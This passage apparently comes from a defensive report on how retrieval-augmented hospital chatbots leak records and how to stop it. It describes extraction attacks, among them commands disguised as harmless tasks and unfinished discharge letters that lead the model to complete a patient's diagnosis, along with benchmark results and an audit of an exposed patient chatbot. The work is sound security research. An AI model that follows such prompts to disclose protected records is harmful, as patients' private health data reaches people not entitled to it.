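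RAG-Thief commands the chatbot to repeat the text it retrieved, so it is not a completion-style attack, even though it involves continuing leaked text. The attacker's own software writes that continuation and uses it as the next search query. Zhang and colleagues describe the other attacks in the benchmark similarly, as a search query joined to an instruction to repeat passages word for word.

The models copied stored text well when they followed the attacker's commands. With GPT-5.1 and the email store, successful replies scored from 81.3% to 98.1%, depending on the attack, on a measure of how completely they reproduced the stored text. Completed letters probably contain more invented text, so these scores are a poor guide to their accuracy.

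### Reaching a record and getting it out

Zhang and colleagues also measured the two halves of each attack separately. Coverage is the number of different passages that the queries retrieved, again as a share of the maximum. The trigger rate is the share of queries for which the reply contained more than about half the wording of at least one retrieved passage. Multiplied together, they give a fair estimate of the leakage:

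$$\text{leakage} \approx \text{trigger rate} \times \text{coverage}$$

The attack by Zeng and colleagues had a trigger rate of 84.5% and coverage of 87.0% on GPT-5.1 with the email store. The product of the two rates is 73.5%, compared with a measured leakage of 69.5%. On DeepSeek-V3, coverage was similar at 85.7%, but the trigger rate was only 0.2%. Both models received nearly the same range of emails, but DeepSeek-V3 almost never repeated them.

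The approximation is sometimes poor. For an attack called IKEA against DeepSeek-V3 with the financial store, the product is 43.9%, but the measured leakage was 22.9%. One likely reason is that a query counts as a success even if the reply contains only one of the passages retrieved for it.

A completion-style prompt that gives the opening of a record will probably retrieve that record, but how often the model then continues the text from it (the trigger rate) is unknown. If coverage were 80%, the formula would give a leakage of 0.8% at a trigger rate of 1% and 72% at a trigger rate of 90%. Existing attacks span nearly that whole range on the same store, so they do not narrow down the trigger rate for completion-style prompts.

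Wording can greatly change the trigger rate. Zhang and colleagues also tested replacing the usual commands with versions that present the copying as a step in a harmless task, using DeepSeek-V3 and the financial store. With the queries of Zeng and colleagues, leakage rose from 7.3% to 59.0%, even though the new version also had to get past a filter on incoming prompts. With the queries for *Follow My Instruction*, it rose only from 57.5% to 59.6%, and with RAG-Thief it fell from 30.3% to 23.1%. The paper's text compares the 59.6% with the 7.3%, which exaggerates the gain because the two figures come from different sets of queries.

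This is the best available evidence that a request for records can succeed because it does not look like one. It comes from one model and one store, and the disguised prompts still contained an instruction. A completion-style prompt leaves out the instruction, which might make it less noticeable or less effective. The early results for Llama-2-7B-Chat suggest it could be both, since unfinished phrases extracted less than the best command.

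### Better models and more faithful systems

Models that follow instructions well tended to leak more in these tests. Across the models that Zhang and colleagues compared, the trigger rate had a correlation of 0.578 with the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test. This means differences in instruction-following account for about a third of the variation in trigger rate between models, which fits the earlier suggestion that obedience contributes to leaks. But all the attacks relied on commands, so models that follow commands well were bound to look worse, and the result may not hold for attacks that use unfinished texts.

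They also found that more faithful systems, meaning those whose answers stick more closely to the retrieved passages, leaked more. Hospitals want faithful answers because a chatbot that departs from the notes may invent a dose. Completing a letter accurately from a patient's notes also requires faithfulness, so the result probably applies here too, though nobody has tested it.

RAG systems commonly include a rewriter, which turns the user's message into several better search queries. Rewriters raised the coverage of poorly designed attacks for the same reason they help users who phrase their questions badly. Rerankers, another common addition, sort the retrieved passages by relevance and had no clear effect on leakage. Zeng and colleagues had found the same about rerankers two years earlier.

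### What the tests leave out

The attackers in these experiments tried to extract as much of the store as possible, whereas an employee looking up a neighbour wants one record. At Duke, the average user ran about 30 tasks on the hospital's chatbot in the period studied, so 200 extraction attempts from one account ought to stand out, but a few half-written letters about one patient would not. A useful test for this kind of attacker would report how often a chosen record leaks within, say, five messages.

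None of the extraction tests gave some users permission to see a record and denied it to others. The stores contained public collections, and any extracted passage counted as a successful attack. The results therefore don't show whether a model would treat an authorized physician and a curious colleague differently if the system instructions identified the user. This distinction matters more for completion-style prompts than for commands, because a physician may well ask the chatbot to finish a letter but has little reason to order it to recite its context.

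The retrieval systems were also traditional ones, in which software fetches a fixed number of passages and the model answers from them. Assistants that search by themselves, such as the one at Hokkaido University Hospital, might fetch more of a patient's record to complete a letter properly. LeakDojo's stores were all in English, and its researchers warn that results may differ in other languages.

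Another gap is that the tests don't cover the newest models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-flash have both had successors since the LeakDojo tests. The extraction tests of Claude described here stop at version 3.7, and the medical study by Pan and colleagues stops at Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model in that study's final round of privacy attacks, but it still failed in 72.84% of scenarios. Newer models may refuse more of the known commands, but the example of SECRET suggests that this wouldn't be reassuring until they have also been tested with new wordings.

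### Chatbots in actual use

Less is known about deployed systems, where researchers need the operator's permission or have to limit themselves to what any visitor could do. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, an early exception from 2024, examined both open-source systems and production ones, including customised GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and can supply with their own files. Its attack commanded the model to repeat text, as did the one that Zhang and colleagues later re-ran, so it too provides little evidence about completion-style attacks.

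In the hospital security review at Duke described earlier, testers failed to reach other patients' charts because the session had no access to them. *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend* (Madrid-García and Rujas, 2026) reports a very different result from an audit of a chatbot for patients. The chatbot, on a public website, answered medical questions from eight documents, including patient-education materials and scientific articles. The researchers have not named the website or the disease it covers.

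With help from Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers first tried eight ways of prompting the chatbot to reveal its system instructions, including direct questions, a request for a translation and a request for a poem. One was a completion-style prompt that gave the typical opening of a set of system instructions and left it unfinished. The chatbot generally deflected the direct requests. The paper does not report a separate result for the completion-style prompt, and none of the prompts targeted patients' data.

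The researchers could get the data without the prompts. Each time a visitor asked a question, the website sent the system instructions and retrieval settings to the visitor's browser, where anyone could read them with the built-in developer tools. The same traffic included the addresses of internal functions that required no login. The researchers could use these functions to list all eight documents and rebuild their full text.

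Another of these functions returned up to 1,000 of the most recent stored exchanges between patients and the chatbot in a single request, with the question, answer and time of each. The records covered several months. They contained no names or other direct identifiers, but people had written about their own health, and a detailed question can identify the person who asked it. The chatbot's published description said it did not store personal information or chat histories.

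The most productive medical test by Zeng and colleagues needed 250 queries to extract 148 cases, whereas here one request could return 1,000 records. Because the request did not involve a model, neither a better-trained model nor a filter that recognised suspicious prompts would have made a difference.

The patients' conversations were still exposed, but they do not count as a leak in the sense used here because they came from a separate database of past chats and never appeared in the model's output. If someone obtains a patient's question or a passage from a confidential document, the chatbot's replies are only one possible source. The operator also has to check what the website sends to browsers and which of its functions work without a login. Otherwise, it may spend weeks testing prompts while the data remain open to anyone.

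Madrid-García and Rujas studied a single website, so the audit does not show how common such faults are. They reported the problems to the developers in April 2026, and the chatbot went offline while the developers worked on fixes.

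## Keeping protected records out of the model's context

A model can't copy a record it never received. If software limits each user's search to the records that user may see, the retriever searches $A(u)$ instead of the whole store $D$, so everything it finds lies within $A(u)$:

$$R(q, A(u)) \subseteq A(u) \quad \text{for every query } q$$

The set of passages at risk is then empty, whether $q$ is a command, a question or an unfinished letter. This argument doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds when the operator switches to a new one. But it holds only if the permissions are right and records reach the context only through this search, and either condition can fail.

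Liu, Wang and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on RAG defences in *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026). Attackers who adapted to the defence recovered protected information in 4% of the studies that measured access restrictions, compared with 38% of those that measured copied text. The gap is only suggestive, because nearly all the researchers tested their own defences and only 11 studies let the attacker adjust over several messages. Access control has also had little testing. On scales from 0 to 1, Bodea and colleagues scored it at 0.65 for relevance in the literature and 0.17 for maturity.

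### Permission-aware retrieval, step by step

Suppose the employee from the earlier example sends the opening of Nora Whitlock's discharge letter to a chatbot that checks permissions.

1. **Authenticate the user.** The software takes the employee's identity from the login. A doctor's name typed at the foot of the letter has no effect.
2. **Work out the entitlement.** The software looks up which records this person may see now. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing companies' AI systems, would have it consider the person's role, the classification of the data, any expiry date on the permission and the purpose of the request. In a hospital, the main question is usually whether the person is treating the patient.
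3. **Filter the store.** The database excludes every chunk outside the entitlement.
4. **Rank the remainder.** The retriever compares the letter's embedding with the permitted chunks only and keeps the top *k*.
5. **Pass on the minimum.** The software removes details that the task doesn't need, which also serves the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. In newer designs that *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes, it also checks permissions again before the text enters the context.

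*AGL-1* also specifies what to log: the query, the user, the decision, the source identifiers and versions, and the reason for allowing, denying or redacting.

When an assistant runs its own searches, the software has to repeat the authorisation check for every search and every document the assistant opens. Otherwise a permitted document can lead the assistant to a forbidden one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) cites a system called Retrieval Pivot, which checks authorisation each time the search follows a link between items.

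### Filtering before or after ranking

Many systems rank the whole store first and then remove what the user may not see. This is easy to add to an existing search, but it makes the results worse. If four of the top five chunks are forbidden, the model gets only one chunk, even when many permitted chunks rank lower. It is also less safe, because protected text has already left the store and only one filter keeps it from reaching the model.

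*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this method as insufficient alone. It considers it adequate to give each chunk an access label that the database checks during the search, provided the operator can keep the labels accurate. For the most sensitive records it favours physically separate stores, although the operator must then duplicate documents that several groups use. Its worked example, an insurance system, combines all three methods.

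Liu and colleagues report that, in one study, ranking text before filtering it by permission exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The filter may then have removed some of that text, so this is not the rate at which replies leaked. In another study, moving the permission check into the database reduced leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, so the case for filtering first depends more on reasoning than on this result.

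A language model can also decide who may see what, but the protection then depends on wording again. *ARBITER* (2025) tested such a filter using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant cases found. Without any filter, scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.43. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives 0.89 for the AI filter over 389 queries, and 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter. In another system the survey cites, a filter for confidential projects found only 74.35% of the relevant cases when users did not name the project, and an attacker can easily leave out the name.

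### What half a letter produces now

With the check in place, the same opening lines can have several results:

- **The record, for someone entitled to it.** Whitlock's own doctor gets the rest of the letter, written from her notes.
- **A refusal.** The employee's search finds nothing about Whitlock, and the chatbot replies that it has no accessible record. The operator should use the same reply for patients who don't exist. A separate message saying "access denied" would confirm that Whitlock is a patient.
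- **Pure fabrication.** The model finishes the letter anyway and invents a diagnosis, which may be right by chance.

An invented letter can harm Whitlock even though it is not a leak. The operator can prevent this by programming the software not to call the model when a request names a patient for whom the permitted search finds no record.

Access control doesn't cover text that the model memorised in training, so a hospital that relies on it has a good reason not to fine-tune the model on patient records.

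### Where the permission check fails

Wrong permissions can expose protected records. A nurse who moves to another ward should lose access to the old ward's patient records. If each chunk of those records carries its own access label, the software has to update every label, and she can still retrieve any chunk it misses. Liu and colleagues report that one group of defences remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5 to 10% of the labels at random. Incomplete deletion can also expose records. Some vector databases only mark an embedding as deleted, and an attacker with access to the index can still turn that embedding back into text until someone rebuilds the index.

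**Shared caches.** To save time, a chatbot may store its replies and reuse them when it receives a similar message. This is especially risky with completion-style prompts, because the doctor and the curious colleague may send exactly the same unfinished letter. If the doctor sends it first, the chatbot gives the colleague the doctor's finished letter from the cache without running a search. The software should either reuse replies only for the user who received them, or check that the next user is allowed to see every source behind the reply.

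**Conversation memory.** Bodea and colleagues warn that stored prompts and replies can resurface in later queries, including other people's. On a shared ward computer, another staff member might continue the doctor's open session and ask about a patient whose notes are still in the context. The stored history also needs protection. The patient chatbot described earlier let anyone fetch stored conversations without logging in.

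**Names in free text.** The employee may be entitled to read the chart of Nora Whitlock's sister, which includes a family history note that Nora has bipolar disorder. A check on whole documents would let that note through. To prevent this, the software would have to recognise Nora's name in the note and remove the sentence, which is much less reliable than checking a label.

Some users are entitled to see only part of a record. If the sick-leave dates that a line manager may see are in the same chunk as the diagnosis, the software must either withhold the dates or disclose the diagnosis. The most dependable solution is to store them as separate fields with separate permissions. Otherwise, the software has to redact the diagnosis before the chunk reaches the model. Little research covers such users, since only 16 of the 118 studies in the survey considered an attacker with legitimate access.

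### Redaction and synthetic records

If a permission check can't separate what a user may see from what they may not, the operator can alter the text itself. Redaction deletes names and other identifiers, while pseudonyms replace them consistently, so that "Nora Whitlock" becomes the same invented name throughout. Both can make records harder to find. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which anonymisation reduced the share of relevant documents found by up to 35%. In the same study, a more selective version still left leakage rates of 0.17 on medical dialogues and 0.33 on emails. Redaction suits a collection of old cases for teaching but makes little sense for a chatbot meant to find a named patient's notes.

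Replacing the original documents with synthetic ones goes further. Software extracts the main attributes of each document and writes a new document from them. The retriever then searches only the new documents, but any details the software didn't extract are lost.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KFS-RAG*, left the store unchanged and altered what the model receives. Their method, keyword-grounded fact substitution, works in four stages:

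1. A small model, GPT-2, drafts an answer from the retrieved text.
2. The software uses GPT-2's attention to pick three phrases in the text that most influenced the draft.
3. It deletes each phrase in turn and measures how much less likely the draft becomes. The phrase with the largest effect is the keyword.
4. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, writes a short set of facts about the keyword. The chatbot's model sees these facts instead of the retrieved text.

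They tested it against prompts that order the chatbot to print its context. The table shows the share of chunks that the most effective of five such prompts recovered, and how closely the chatbot's normal answers matched reference answers (ROUGE-L, where higher is better). The general questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages.

| Text given to the model | Medical: chunks recovered | Medical: answer score | General: chunks recovered | General: answer score |
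|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 43.5% | 0.136 | 21.5% | 0.593 |
| Paraphrased passages | 26.8% | 0.119 | 10.6% | 0.498 |
| Synthetic records | 22.6% | 0.128 | 7.9% | 0.358 |
| Facts about the keyword | 16.4% | 0.127 | 5.6% | 0.474 |
| Facts about random words | 17.5% | 0.121 | 5.9% | 0.070 |
| Nothing | – | 0.113 | – | 0.067 |

Fact substitution leaked less than paraphrasing or synthetic records, and it added only about 0.6 seconds to a query that normally took six. However, facts about random words leaked almost as little. The protection therefore seems to come mainly from giving the model less text, while the choice of keyword affects answer quality. The medical scores are a weak measure of that quality, because a model with no retrieved text did nearly as well.

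Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with a simple instruction telling the model to ignore or refuse injected requests. They conclude that this instruction sharply reduces answer quality. Their results support this for one set of questions (0.093 against 0.140), but on the general questions in the table, the scores were close (0.465 against 0.474) and the model leaked less with the instruction.

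A completion-style prompt would probably defeat the purpose of fact substitution. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks who made a part of the James Webb Space Telescope, and the method passes on exactly that fact. When the user adds an instruction to print the context, the software picks a different keyword and passes on only a general sentence about the telescope. A prompt consisting of half a discharge letter contains no such instruction, so the software would treat it as an ordinary request and pass on the fact most relevant to finishing the letter, which is the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and they tested only single messages.

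### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a system's answers. Let $M$ be the chatbot, including its random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two stores that differ in a single record. The chatbot is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible replies,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

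A small $\varepsilon$ means the replies are almost the same with or without the record, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose that without Whitlock's record the chatbot would say 1% of the time that she has bipolar disorder. If $\delta$ is close to zero, adding her record can raise this to at most 2.7% when $\varepsilon$ is 1. When $\varepsilon$ is 10, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000, so the formula no longer gives a useful limit in this example.

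One way to meet the definition is to split the retrieved documents into groups, have the model answer from each group, and add random noise when combining the answers. Suppose someone asks which side effect the clinic's patients report most often. Nine of ten groups might vote for "fatigue", and removing one patient's note can change only one vote. If someone asks for Whitlock's diagnosis, perhaps only one group has the answer, and the noise hides its vote. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines this approach with a private test of whether an answer is stable enough to release.

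The method therefore suits questions about many patients, but it can't accurately complete one patient's letter, even for her doctor, because the definition doesn't depend on who is asking. The protection also applies to one record at a time, so if a record means a single document, a patient with 40 notes in the store is much less protected than a patient with one.

Repeated questions also weaken the guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so 100 answers at 0.1 each total 10. *Private-RAG* (2025) tracks the privacy loss for each document and permanently withdraws a document from retrieval once its budget runs out. According to Liu and colleagues, this let the system answer hundreds of queries at a total $\varepsilon$ of about 10, where simple addition would have required about 1,000. No hospital could accept permanently losing access to patients' charts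 in this way.

*ScoreShield* (2026) explains that making only the search private is generally not enough when the model can read the sensitive text and quote it. The operator has to either add the noise while the model writes the answer or create a private synthetic copy of the whole store once and search that instead. Once the copy exists, searching it uses up no more of the privacy budget.

### Hiding data from the provider and hiding it from the user

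A hospital that sends retrieved notes to an outside company's model also exposes them to that company, and preventing this does not stop users from extracting protected records. *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cases where the user may see everything but the provider should not. A small local model replaces sensitive names and values with plausible aliases, which must be consistent with each other. If Saudi Arabia becomes Qatar, for example, Riyadh has to become Doha. The outside model answers using the aliases, and the local software then restores the originals.

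The best combination hid the sensitive information and gave the right answer for 83.67% of 600 questions. The local models scored between about 75% and 78% on a stricter test of whether they hid every sensitive item in the documents. The test questions came from fields such as law and finance, but not medicine. Because the software restores the real names in the reply, a curious employee would receive Whitlock's letter in full, even though the provider would see a version with the names replaced.

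Fact substitution hides most of the retrieved text from the model that answers the user, but DeepSeek-V3 has to process all of that text to extract the facts. If an outside company runs DeepSeek-V3, that company still receives all the retrieved text.

Encryption protects the stored data, including the embeddings, from someone who steals or copies the database. Embeddings can disclose nearly as much as the text. In one study cited by Liu and colleagues, an attack rebuilt text from unprotected embeddings with a BLEU score of 83, and encrypting the embeddings lowered the score to 12. But the model has to read the retrieved passages unencrypted, so encryption doesn't stop it from quoting them.

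In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) describe an encrypted system that authenticates the user, decrypts only that user's private store, combines it with public documents and ranks the result. All ten leakage attacks they tried, seven of them prompt-based, recovered 0% of the private data. The prompt-based attacks failed because the private data were isolated from the documents the attacker could search, which access control would achieve without encryption. Encryption also protects the stored files, but the security proof assumes that special hardware keeps the keys secret.

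Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that strict isolation may conflict with a shared index. That matters in a hospital, where many staff use the same patient's chart. The hospital would have to manage keys by patient or team, and assigning a key wrongly would have the same effect as setting a permission wrongly.

### Official guidance

Recent guidance emphasizes access control. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, recommends fine-grained permissions in the vector database and strict separation of data belonging to different groups of users. The new edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications, released in August (OWASP, 2026), ranks disclosure of sensitive information second and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

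In October 2025, the joint conference of Germany's data-protection authorities issued 18 pages of legal and technical guidance for companies and public bodies that use RAG or plan to, as announced in DSK's *Datenschutzkonferenz veröffentlicht Orientierungshilfe zu KI-Systemen mit Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025). In BayLfD's *AI in a nutshell 1*, Bavaria's data-protection commissioner takes the view that strict separation between organisations, with suitable configuration, removes the fear of disclosing internal information to other users of the same model. This separation addresses disclosure to outsiders, but it doesn't settle which of the hospital's own employees may read Whitlock's notes.

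Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), a law firm's summary that draws on German and European guidance, recommends measures including strict access control, pseudonyms and retrieval filters. It also recommends minimal logging, which is in tension with the detailed records that *AGL-1* asks for. A hospital can do both by logging which documents the software retrieved, for whom and under which permission, but not the text of the notes. Logged prompts need the same care, because a prompt made of half a discharge letter already contains a patient's name.

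## Detecting and blocking extraction in prompts and outputs

Even with a permission check, a protected record can reach the model's context, for example through an outdated label or a note in a relative's chart. Other defences then try to keep it from the user by inspecting the prompt, the model's activations or the reply. Most look for signs of an attack, but a completion-style prompt contains few, because a half-written letter from a curious colleague can be identical to one from the patient's own doctor.

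### Warnings in the system instructions

The defence with the least overhead is a sentence or two in the system instructions telling the model not to disclose private details from the retrieved text, which adds only a few tokens to each query. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested such a warning against six attacks. In most settings, it reduced how much retrieved text the models reproduced. The exception was IKEA, an attack from *Silent Leaks* that uses ordinary-looking questions instead of commands.

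The closest test with unfinished text involves S²MIA, the half-document attack described earlier. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that S²MIA's developers could reduce its accuracy almost to that of guessing with simple changes to the system instructions. That is encouraging, but a reply could still state the patient's diagnosis even if it overlapped too little with the original document to show that the store contains it.

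A warning also works only if the model follows it. When Pan and colleagues instructed models to follow privacy law, the models still failed in about two-thirds of cases. A general warning also doesn't specify which patients a particular user is treating.

### Classifying prompts

A prompt classifier checks the user's message before the search and blocks it if it looks like an attack. Operators often use a second language model for this, which adds one model call per message.

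Naseh and colleagues tested two classifiers on prompts from seven published attacks, including their own. One was Lakera Guard, a commercial filter that detects attempts to manipulate a model. The other was GPT-4o, which they prompted with a few examples to label each message as natural or as an attempt to probe the context.

| Type of prompt | Flagged by GPT-4o | Flagged by Lakera |
|---|---|---|
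| Role-play that asks for all documents | 99.8% | 100% |
| Command to copy the preceding text | 100% | 58.4% |
| Text sample with a short command to repeat the context | 92.8% | 13.4% |
| Question whether a text is in the context | 100% | 16.0% |
| Text with masked words | 92.8% | 97.4% |
| Half a document with an instruction (S²MIA) | 62.6% | 7.0% |
| Natural yes/no questions | 1.2% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o flagged nearly every explicit command but only 62.6% of the partial documents. Even the partial documents included an instruction to use closely matching text and a format for the reply, which gave the classifier cues for detection. A fragment without these cues would probably be harder to flag, though Naseh and colleagues did not test one.

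The natural questions come from their own method, the Interrogation Attack. The attacker, who already has a document, asks 30 questions about it and uses the share of correct answers to judge whether the store contains it. The attack therefore extracts no new text, but it shows how little these classifiers can detect when a message looks like normal use. In LeakDojo's tests, commands disguised as a step in a harmless task also got past a filter on incoming prompts.

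Naseh and colleagues conclude that the two classifiers let most ordinary questions through, but Lakera flagged 12.6% of the questions in one of their two sets, a higher rate than for the half-documents. At Duke, where staff ran 80,465 tasks, that rate would mean more than 10,000 blocked messages. Neither set consisted of requests to finish a letter, so a hospital would have to measure false alarms on its own staff's drafts. A classifier strict enough to stop fragments might also block many of those drafts.

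Rewriting the message before the search can remove an attacker's wording, but in tests on three collections of scientific and medical documents, rewriting by GPT-4o made almost no difference to whether the search found the target document. Prompts containing half of a document retrieved that document 94.5 to 99.9% of the time. The retrieval step of a completion-style attack therefore seems easy, at least for someone who has half the text.

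### Reading the model's activations

Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CONTROLNET*, describe a firewall that examines the model's activations instead of the words of the prompt. It needs a sample of legitimate queries from each group of users, called anchors. When a new query $q$ arrives, the software measures how far its activations lie from those of the anchors $q_j$:

$$\text{ASI}^{(l)}(q) = \sum_j \left\lVert f^{(l)}(q) - f^{(l)}(q_j) \right\rVert^2$$

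Here $f^{(l)}$ is the list of activations at layer $l$, and ASI stands for activation shift index. A high ASI means the query is unlike that group's normal requests. For suspicious queries, a small added network can push the activations back towards the normal range, which steers the reply away from disclosure.

The firewall was very good at recognising prompts written to extract data, with an AUROC of 0.984 to 0.996 across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues used a language model to write the 1,000 prompts, which covered ten types of attack. The paper does not list the types, so it is unclear whether any were completion-style.

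The firewall performed worse when users asked for data outside their role, a case closer to the problem considered here. In a simulated hospital with four roles, AUROC was 0.909 to 0.915, but the firewall classified only 67 to 72% of requests correctly. The difference suggests that the index ranked requests fairly well but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Yao and colleagues blame the similarity between the roles' documents.

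Even so, the roles in this test dealt with very different topics. In the examples, a doctor asks for the hospital's revenue and a human-resources manager asks about a patient's symptoms. A nurse who looks up a patient on another ward is a harder case, because her legitimate requests are also about patients. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their firewall controls access by topic and can't filter individual words. It could easily accept a prompt containing half a discharge letter from someone who writes such letters every day.

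The index also seems to depend heavily on wording. It worked better in the model's early layers, which Yao and colleagues attribute to those layers keeping more of the raw input. When they replaced a few words in the extraction prompts with synonyms, AUROC fell by more than 0.1 in every experiment. Operators can check for this weakness by testing the firewall on paraphrases of prompts it already catches.

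ControlNET requires access to the model's activations, so it only suits operators who run the model themselves. Answer quality, measured by BERTScore F1, fell by 0.01 to 0.02 with the correcting network switched on. Yao and colleagues describe ControlNET as low-overhead but report no response times. They show detection trade-offs as curves instead of giving a single false-alarm rate.

In a comparison with ControlNET, two methods based on wording the instructions more carefully scored an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.34. This is weak evidence against such instructions, because they are meant to change the model's reply and don't naturally produce a score for telling attacks from harmless prompts.

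### Reducing position bias

Language models often use text at the beginning and end of their context better than text in the middle. *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* linked models' copying of retrieved text on command to their failure to use context effectively, and reported that removing this position bias greatly reduced extraction.

The attacks in that study relied on commands. A completion-style prompt works better when the model uses its context well, because the model must find the diagnosis among the retrieved notes and put it in the right part of the letter. Removing position bias could have no effect on such a prompt, or could make the completed letter more accurate. An operator considering this change should compare how many protected fields the model discloses with and without it. Head competition steering also acts during generation, but its tests used harmful instructions,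 not private records.

### Planting markers in the retrieved text

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CanaryRAG, a defense that adapts an idea from software security. Some programs place a known value, called a canary, beside protected memory and stop if that value changes. CanaryRAG puts random strings of characters into the retrieved passages before the model reads them. The strings have no meaning, so an ordinary answer should leave them out, but a model that copies a passage will usually copy them too. The software checks the reply a few words at a time and stops it if one of the strings appears.

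An attacker might get the model to omit the markers or change their form. CanaryRAG therefore also sends the user's message to a small model in parallel, with an instruction to output the markers. If too few come back, CanaryRAG treats the message as an attack, on the assumption that it interfered with the instruction.

Xie and colleagues tested three chatbots, each with 500 stored passages, and allowed up to 1,500 attempts per attack. The next table shows the share of passages that two attacks recovered from the medical chatbot. Its last two columns show leakage across all three chatbots and the computation required, both relative to an undefended system. RAGFort, one of the alternative defenses, separates topics in the index and restricts what the model can generate.

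| Defence | Pirates of the RAG | RAG-Thief | Relative leakage | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 73.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reranking | 95.0% | 72.4% | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Summarising passages | 76.0% | 65.4% | 0.67 | 4.80 |
| RAGFort | 50.2% | 37.8% | 0.60 | 3.25 |
| CanaryRAG | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.04 | 1.90 |

CanaryRAG nearly doubled the computation, but response times hardly changed because the two requests run in parallel. It detected 99.2% of ordinary extraction attacks, and 94.1% and 95.6% of two kinds designed to evade it. Without the second request, it detected only 51.8% and 23.4% of these evasive attacks, respectively. It wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of harmless questions, which would be about 120 of Duke's 80,465 tasks.

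These results do not show that CanaryRAG would stop an attack that asks the chatbot to complete a letter. Both attacks tell the chatbot to repeat retrieved text, and the researchers counted a passage as recovered only if the output closely matched its wording and meaning. They say they aim to prevent someone from rebuilding a large part of the store, and they do not claim to protect individual facts or records.

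Xie and colleagues did not test whether a letter that copies only some fields would carry a marker. They place a marker at the start of each sentence, which detected 94.1% of the evasive attacks, compared with 88.4% for markers between passages. If the model copies a whole sentence from Nora Whitlock's notes, it may copy a marker too, but a marker is unlikely to appear if the model takes only the words "bipolar disorder" and writes its own sentence around them.

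The second request may not help either. Half a letter contains no instruction to hide the markers, so the small model might output them as ordered and trigger no alarm. If it finishes the letter instead, CanaryRAG would raise an alarm, but it would also raise one for Whitlock's doctor.

The false-alarm rate could also be higher in a hospital. Xie and colleagues measured it on questions and assume that legitimate word-for-word quotation usually involves public texts. But doctors' letters often legitimately repeat sentences from private notes. To test both problems, an operator could store invented patient records containing markers, request letters that need one, three or all of the fields, and count how often the markers appear for authorized and unauthorized users.

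### Checking the finished reply

An output filter compares the reply with the retrieved text before the user sees it. Suppose Nora Whitlock's note contains these sixteen words:

> Nora Whitlock, born 14 March. Diagnosis: bipolar disorder. Lithium carbonate 800 mg daily. Emergency contact: sister.

The chatbot's partly invented letter says:

> Ms Whitlock, born 14 March, was treated on our ward for bipolar disorder. She is going home on lithium carbonate, 600 mg daily, and we will see her again in six weeks.

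**Verbatim matching** looks for a long run of identical words. The longest run here, ignoring punctuation, is "Whitlock born 14 March". A filter that requires 20 matching tokens, the length Zeng and colleagues used to count copying, would let the letter through. A four-word minimum would stop it, but would also stop most other replies that mention a patient's name and birthday.

**A similarity threshold** allows for gaps and changes. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Ten words qualify in this case. The note has 16 words and the passage 32, so the score, in its usual balanced form, is

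$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times 10}{16 + 32} \approx 0.42$$

This score is below 0.5, the threshold Xie and colleagues used when counting recovered passages, so the letter passes again. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch it, but adding another paragraph of invented text would lower the score further without removing the diagnosis.

Comparing meaning instead of wording may catch the paraphrased diagnosis, but Xie and colleagues point out that a legitimate answer also draws on the retrieved text, so its meaning can be just as close to the source. If Whitlock's doctor and the curious employee received the same letter, it would get the same score in both cases.

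**Field-level matching** blocks a reply $y$ if it contains any value in $F(q,u)$, the values that this user may not see. The employee's letter gets the dose wrong but contains the protected birthday, diagnosis and medication, so the filter blocks it. Whitlock's doctor may see all the fields, so $F(q,u)$ is empty and the letter goes through.

| Filter | Employee's letter | Whitlock's doctor receives the same letter |
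|---|---|---|
| 20 identical tokens in a row | Missed | Allowed |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | Missed | Allowed |
| ROUGE-L above 0.4 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Protected field values | Blocked | Allowed |

Field-level matching has to recognise paraphrases and other formats, such as "14/03" for the birthday. The operator would have to leave out short, common values such as "female", or match them only when they appear beside the patient's name. The filter also needs data on which fields each user may see. If the software has this before the search, it should keep restricted fields out of the context altogether. The filter is then most useful as a second check, for example when a diagnosis is in a relative's chart or the software is about to reuse a stored reply.

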